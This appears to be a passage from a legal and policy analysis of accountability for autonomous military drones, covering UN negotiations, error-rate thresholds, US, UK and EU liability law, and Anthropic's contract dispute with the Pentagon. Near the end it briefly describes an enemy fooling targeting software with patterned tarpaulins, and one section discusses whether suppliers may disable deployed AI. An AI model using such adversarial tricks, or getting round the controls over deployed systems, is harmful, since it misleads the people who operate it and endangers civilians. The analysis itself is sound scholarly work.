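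Delegates were still disputing basic terms on 3 September, the day before the group adopted its report, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia wanted both "responsible" and "accountable" throughout the main sentence. The American delegate asked for time to consider whether "accountability" meant the same as "responsibility" or meant holding violators to account. The difference matters because a state can be responsible for an attack without punishing anyone.

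The duty to investigate had already become weaker. A British delegate noticed that the words about investigation, reporting and appropriate action had disappeared, which left the purpose of the internal mechanisms unstated. The United States wanted to replace "must" with "need to" because it thought the sentence did not reflect a current legal obligation. Russia preferred "are encouraged to", and Panama wanted to keep "must".

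A firm duty to investigate would be especially useful for autonomous weapons. States already have to investigate suspected war crimes, but an apparent software error may not look like one. Without an investigation, nobody would learn whether the error was unavoidable or whether a commander had ignored the operating limits.

Türkiye also asked to limit the duty to prevent and suppress violations to a state's own territory, because it considered "jurisdiction" a contested concept. Many states use armed drones mainly abroad, so this change would have excluded most of their drone attacks from the duty, although their other duties to control their forces would still have applied.

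The adopted report contains measures on responsibility and accountability, as the Chair told the preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. But it omits the earlier requirement that weapons be traceable. Pakistan's delegate had warned that he could not see how to ensure accountability without that requirement. That seems right, since investigators who cannot reconstruct why a drone fired will struggle to tell whether the order or the software was at fault.

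Good records could make some violations easier to discover. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. A drone's log could reveal a violation that nobody reports, provided that the army keeps the log and lets investigators see it.

### Would a published threshold excuse the errors it permits?

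If a government published the maximum rate at which its drones may attack civilians, investigators could check conduct against that limit. An official who approved a drone without evidence that it met the limit could not easily claim to have acted reasonably. The same would be true of a commander who used the drone in conditions in which it had not been tested, or an army that kept flying it after it had far exceeded the limit in war.

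Setting a limit on a drone's error rate creates a risk that everyone will treat errors below the limit as acceptable. Each time a drone wrongly killed a family, the army could respond that the drone was performing as approved. This would not be a complete legal defence, because under the Articles on State Responsibility a state cannot make a breach lawful by permitting it in its own rules. But if the law is read as excusing reasonable mistakes, compliance with a respected standard would be good evidence that the mistake was reasonable, so a lax limit could protect the state that set it.

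An overall limit is also a poor way to detect wrongdoing in individual attacks. Suppose the limit is one wrongful attack per 1,000 civilian vehicles encountered, and a fleet of drones encounters 10,000. At exactly the permitted rate, the fleet would wrongly attack ten of them on average. Under the conventional 5 percent significance test, outsiders would need to find at least 16 wrongful attacks to conclude from the number alone that the fleet had exceeded the limit. They would also need to know how many vehicles it had encountered, and usually only the army has that figure.

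A threshold would therefore strengthen accountability only if it governed nothing but the weapon's approval. The army would still have to investigate every known false engagement, because a drone can stay within its overall limit while a commander misuses it or while it attacks one kind of vehicle far too often. The state could also owe compensation for every such attack, since a victim's loss is the same whether or not the fleet was within the limit. A government that expects ten wrongful attacks can set aside the money before the first one.

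## Who can be sued, and who pays?

International law obliges states to make reparation for wrongful attacks but seldom lets victims claim it themselves. Most victims would have to sue under the domestic law of the country that attacked them or the country where the weapon was made. American law protects the government from nearly all such suits and also gives weapons manufacturers substantial protection. Victims who receive money usually get it as a voluntary payment.

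### Why American courts seldom hear these claims

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress gave general consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue over negligence by federal employees much as they could sue a private employer. But the Act's exceptions bar claims over almost any attack by a military drone.

Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, the US government is immune from claims arising from its forces' combatant activities in wartime and from claims for injuries in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court applied the foreign-country exception even where the wrongful act happened in the United States. A programmer's mistake in Ohio therefore cannot support a claim against the government if the drone injures someone in Iraq. The government is also immune from claims over discretionary policy judgements, such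 as how much safety to give up for combat effectiveness, but this immunity does not apply when an official ignores a mandatory rule.

American service members also cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service, under *Feres v. United States* (1950). That rule would stop the family of the American pilot killed by a Patriot battery in 2003 from suing the Army. Suing the responsible officer would not help, because a 1988 law makes the United States the defendant whenever a federal employee was acting within the job, and the same exceptions then apply.

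The Military Claims Act covers some harm abroad but excludes combat and claims by service members, according to *Military Claims Act*, a guide by the law firm Kreindler. The Foreign Claims Act also excludes combat, except for some accidents and malfunctions of aircraft on their way to or from a combat mission. A lorry driver's family might therefore have a claim if a drone returning from a combat mission crashed into the lorry, but not if the drone attacked it.

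### The airliner and the Aegis system

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The crew of the Vincennes, which carried the Aegis air defence system, mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

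Relatives sued the United States for negligence and several companies for defects in the design of Aegis, which they blamed for the misidentification. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled against them on both claims. It held that a "time of war" can exist without a formal declaration, and that the government is immune regardless of how carefully its forces acted and "whether the missiles we employ turn out to be 'smart' or dumb".

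The court gave three reasons for the combat exception. Congress did not want the fear of lawsuits to make troops too cautious in battle. War also harms so many innocent people that it would make little sense to compensate only the victims of negligence. And few Americans would want to punish service members for what they did to save their own lives.

Some of this reasoning does not fit an autonomous drone well, because the drone has no life to save and an engineer who tests its software months before a battle ought to be cautious. But the exception depends on whether the act was a combatant activity, so these differences probably would not remove the government's immunity.

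Private companies do not share the government's immunity. But the court held that federal law displaced the claims against the makers of Aegis, because in combat neither the government nor its suppliers owe a duty of care to people against whom the military directs force. The court noted that the airliner had left a partly military airport, was flying near a combat zone and had not told the ship that it was civilian. A lorry driver far from any fighting could argue that his case is different. On a broad reading of the decision, though, his claim could also fail, because an authorised drone that targeted him by mistake still directed force at him.

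Secrecy is another obstacle. Other relatives sued the United States and 12 contractors in *Nejad v. United States* (1989), in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. The defendants argued that the case would expose state secrets. The same argument succeeded in 1991, when the family of a sailor killed aboard the USS Stark sued the makers of the ship's automatic defensive gun. An autonomous drone's test records would probably be just as secret.

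### When a supplier shares the government's protection

Manufacturers' main defence comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, since water pressure held it shut, and a jury awarded him $725,000. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

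1. officials approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the finished product matched them; and
3. the supplier told the government about any dangers that only the supplier knew of.

The Court reasoned that choosing a military design is a discretionary function of the government. If juries could hold suppliers liable for such choices, suppliers would pass the cost on to the government through higher prices. The duty to warn exists because a supplier might otherwise keep quiet about a danger to avoid losing the contract.

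The defence applies to suits by civilians as well as by service members. In *Miller v. United Technologies Corp.*, a court held that it also covers equipment the American government buys for sale to another country, so it can apply to drones that allies buy through the Pentagon.

Lower courts have disagreed about whether the defence covers manufacturing defects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*. It should seldom cover them, because a badly made part usually does not meet its specifications.

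### How a performance requirement could help or hurt

Suppose the Department requires a drone to attack no more than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles of each class, and the supplier meets the limit and discloses every weakness it knows about. If the drone then destroys a civilian lorry, the supplier can argue that officials considered this risk and accepted it. A requirement for "sufficient confidence", the phrase in the Pentagon's directive, would support that argument much less because it is imprecise.

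If the drone actually attacks 1 in 200 lorries, it does not conform to the specified error rate and the supplier loses this defence. A single wrongful attack would not prove this, so the victim's family would need records from the whole fleet.

A supplier that meets the required error rate may still be liable. In *Boyle*, the Court described a government contract for an air conditioner that specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it. State law could still require a safety feature, because the supplier could include it and still meet the contract. An error rate, like cooling capacity, specifies performance without specifying the design. If the family argues that a second camera would have prevented the attack, and no official ever considered one, the supplier cannot easily claim that the government chose to do without it.

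Suppliers therefore have a reason to seek approval for particular features, such as the cameras, the confidence cut-off and the contents of the training data. The scope of approval is less clear for a trained program, because nobody chose the mistakes it makes. Justice Brennan, dissenting in *Boyle*, objected that approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. That objection is stronger when the Pentagon has fewer testers to examine what it buys.

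*Boyle* gives suppliers of standard products little protection. If an officer orders stock helicopters by model number, the Court said, the government has no significant interest in which way their hatches open. The same would apply to a commercial drone that the Department bought without modification. A supplier that tested 20 versions of its software and reported only the one that passed might fail the third condition, on warnings, if the other results revealed a danger that the government did not know about.

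### What *Hencely v. Fluor* changed

Contractors also provide services in war zones, and for years some courts gave them broader protection. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), Iraqis who said they had been abused at Abu Ghraib prison sued two companies whose interpreters and interrogators had worked there. A federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the claims. It held that a contractor cannot be sued in tort for its part in combatant activities over which the military kept command authority.

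The Supreme Court rejected that approach in April 2026, in a case about a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram air base. The bomber, an Afghan employee of a subcontractor, killed five people and severely injured Winston Hencely, an American soldier who confronted him. The Army blamed the main contractor, Fluor, for failing to supervise the bomber, who had built the device inside the base with tools he did not need for his job. *Feres* prevented Hencely from suing the government, so he sued Fluor.

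In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to let a suit against a military contractor go ahead. The Court held that working in a war zone does not protect a contractor from state law if the government neither ordered nor authorised the contractor's conduct. Any protection would cover only what a court can reasonably treat as "the military's own conduct or decision". The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026), describes the ruling as replacing a blanket rule with an inquiry into the contractor's specific conduct.

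A drone's manufacturer needs to establish who made each decision. The military decides to launch the drone and where it may search, but it does not choose to have a faulty camera fitted at the factory. A supplier that departs from the military's instructions now has much less legal protection.

It is unclear how much *Hencely* helps foreign civilians. The majority did not discuss *Koohi*, and Hencely was a soldier on the contractor's own side, not someone the military had directed force against. If a defective drone attacks an American soldier by mistake, the soldier may therefore have a better claim against its manufacturer than a foreign lorry driver would. That would be hard to defend morally, since only the soldier agreed to serve in a war.

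Justice Alito warned in dissent that juries in such trials would judge military decisions and lawyers would cross-examine commanders. The concern is reasonable for drones, because a supplier would probably blame the officer who launched the drone. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that contractors are likely to reconsider their prices and the risks they accept.

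### Britain and the European Union

Under the British doctrine of combat immunity, soldiers and their commanders owe no duty of care in battle. The Supreme Court interpreted the doctrine narrowly in *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013). Some of the claims arose after one British tank fired on another in Iraq in 2003. The claimants argued that the ministry should have fitted equipment for telling friend from foe and given crews better training in recognising vehicles. The court let these claims proceed by four votes to three. It held that combat immunity covers active operations but not earlier decisions about equipment and training, but it also said that courts should avoid imposing unrealistic duties.

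A British soldier injured by an autonomous drone could sue the Ministry of Defence for buying it without adequate testing, but an American soldier could not bring the same claim against the Pentagon. Foreign civilians face more obstacles in British courts. The government has a defence for some acts of state that it authorises abroad, and a 2021 law generally bars injury claims from overseas operations after six years.

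The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must pay for death, injury and some kinds of property damage caused by a defective product, even if they were not negligent. The directive counts software as a product and covers defects from updates under the manufacturer's control. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

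Unlike the EU's AI Act, which exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, the directive does not exclude military products. A European company that sells targeting software to an army could therefore be liable under the directive, although no court has yet tested this.

The directive would still have several limits. It applies to suppliers, not to a commander's decisions. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so judges would have to decide what safety a bystander may expect of a weapon. If the attack happened outside the EU, judges might have to apply another country's law instead. A driver's family could not claim for a lorry he used only for work, because the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes.

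### Payments without liability

Governments that deny any legal duty to pay may still offer money, called an *ex gratia* payment. The United States announced such payments soon after the Vincennes attack, while insisting that Iran was ultimately responsible. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and the two countries settled eight years after the attack. Families received $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. After the Kunduz hospital attack, the United States offered only about $6,000 for each death.

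A law passed in 2019 authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on payments for civilian harm. That would cover 500 payments of $6,000, or only ten of $300,000, the higher Vincennes rate. Nobody has a right to a payment, and a family that receives nothing cannot appeal to a court.

Officials can make these payments to victims of autonomous weapons without first establishing whether the software, the supplier or the commander was at fault, which might take years. But the payments put little pressure on anyone to fix what went wrong, because the supplier pays nothing and the sums are tiny compared with the cost of most weapons.

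### What contracts can shift

A contract can determine who ultimately pays for a victim's claim, but it cannot take the claim away. Under a 1958 law, the Pentagon can agree to cover a supplier's losses from "unusually hazardous" risks. This indemnity could help victims by ensuring that the supplier can pay, but it would also weaken the supplier's financial reason to prevent mistakes.

Under a warranty, by contrast, the supplier promises the government a certain performance, and usually has to repair the product or refund money if it falls short. For example, a supplier might warrant an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and also agree to pay $500,000 for every wrongful attack. If the fleet will encounter 10,000 civilian vehicles, the supplier should expect to pay $5 million for ten such attacks, and will add that to its price. The government still pays in the end, but a supplier that halves the error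 rate saves $2.5 million. This works only if somebody reliably counts the wrongful attacks.

### Anthropic's refusal

Suppliers can also try to restrict what the government does with their software. Anthropic, an American AI company, supplied the Pentagon with its language model Claude on terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

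*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of both sides' reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He said the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail and were not meant to second-guess military operations. Anthropic also argued that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

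The Pentagon objected to a private company limiting what the armed forces could lawfully do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. He also warned that the company might disable or alter the model during a war. Armed forces have good reason not to depend on a supplier's permission during a battle.

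On 27 February 2026, the day after Anthropic publicly refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He did so under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

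In August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the statute. She also accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The limits on use existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used a deployed model, alter the model or shut it down.

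On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other statute. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It considered balancing the risks of new technology to be the defense secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

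In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

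The California and Washington rulings concern the government's treatment of a supplier, not liability if Claude chose the wrong target. But a supplier's restrictions on how its software is used could matter in a later lawsuit. A supplier that tells the Pentagon in writing that its software is too unreliable for a particular use has given the sort of warning that *Boyle* requires. If it must accept "any lawful use", it can no longer restrict that use, but it can still give the warning and would be wise to do so.

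### Who may switch the software off?

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, addresses Michael's fear of interference. It requires contracts to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that national security agencies rely on, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). A company may make such changes with the government's prior approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

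The rule has a sensible purpose, since it would be dangerous to rely on a drone that its manufacturer could switch off in flight. But if the manufacturer discovers that its software mistakes grain lorries for missile launchers, it can only warn the Pentagon and wait, because it cannot ground the drones or install a correction by itself.

Liability should follow that control. Once the supplier has given a clear warning and offered a correction, the government is responsible for any delay. But victims usually cannot sue the government. A contract could partly solve this by requiring the Pentagon to answer safety warnings within a fixed time and to suspend autonomous attacks on the affected type of target until it answers.

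### One lorry and four causes

Suppose an American drone is hunting truck-mounted missile launchers in a foreign war. It selects a grain lorry by mistake, destroys it and kills the driver. His family wants to sue in the United States. The table compares four possible causes.

| Cause | Who could be liable | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor defect | The sensor's manufacturer, and perhaps the drone's | The US government, voluntarily; the supplier replaces the sensors |
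| A search area that the commander drew wrongly | Nobody in a civil court | The US government, voluntarily |
| Retraining that nobody reviewed | The supplier, if it retrained the software without approval | The supplier or its insurer if the claim survives; otherwise the US government, voluntarily |
| Enemy deception | The enemy state, or a supplier that hid a known weakness | Possibly nobody |

**The sensor defect.** A batch of thermal cameras left the factory with poor seals, and condensation made the lorry look like a launcher. The cameras did not meet their specifications, so *Boyle* should not protect the manufacturer. *Hencely* also helps the family, because the military never decided to use leaking cameras. The manufacturer would rely on *Koohi* and argue that it owed no duty of care to a person against whom the military directed force. The family would also have to prove the defect,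 which is difficult if the drone destroyed itself in the attack. The government could use its warranty to obtain new cameras for the fleet, but the family would receive nothing under it.

In the case of the wrongly drawn area, the commander entered one coordinate incorrectly, so the search area included a busy civilian road. The drone worked as designed. The government is immune both because the attack was a combatant activity and because it happened abroad. The family cannot avoid this immunity by suing the commander, who could still face discipline or, in a serious case, military prosecution. They might argue that the supplier's map display made the error easy to make, but that argument would fail under *Boyle* if the Pentagon had approved the display in detail and knew of the problem.

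In the case of the unreviewed retraining, new software finds more launchers but also attacks more lorries, and nobody checked it before the mission. If the supplier installed it without the approval its contract required, this is the family's strongest case, because the government had not approved the design and the supplier had departed from the government's instructions, much as Fluor had. *Koohi* remains an obstacle, but the supplier might prefer to settle. If an Army unit retrained the software itself, the family has no effective claim, even if the unit ignored a mandatory review.

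The government could have to pay full damages for the same mistake if it happened inside the United States. If the same drone hit a lorry on a Nevada highway during a test, the exceptions for combat and foreign injuries would not apply, and ignoring a mandatory review is not a protected policy judgement.

An enemy could discover that a certain pattern of tarpaulin makes the software misidentify vehicles as missile launchers, and give such tarpaulins to unsuspecting drivers. If the aircraft then attacks a driver, the enemy state may be responsible under international law, but foreign states are generally immune in American courts. The US government is also immune, and could blame the enemy and offer no compensation.

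*Boyle* would probably protect the supplier if it had found the weakness and told the Pentagon, which used the drone anyway. The defence would fail if the supplier had hidden the weakness. To prove that it had, the family would need the supplier's internal test records, which the government could ask the court to keep secret.
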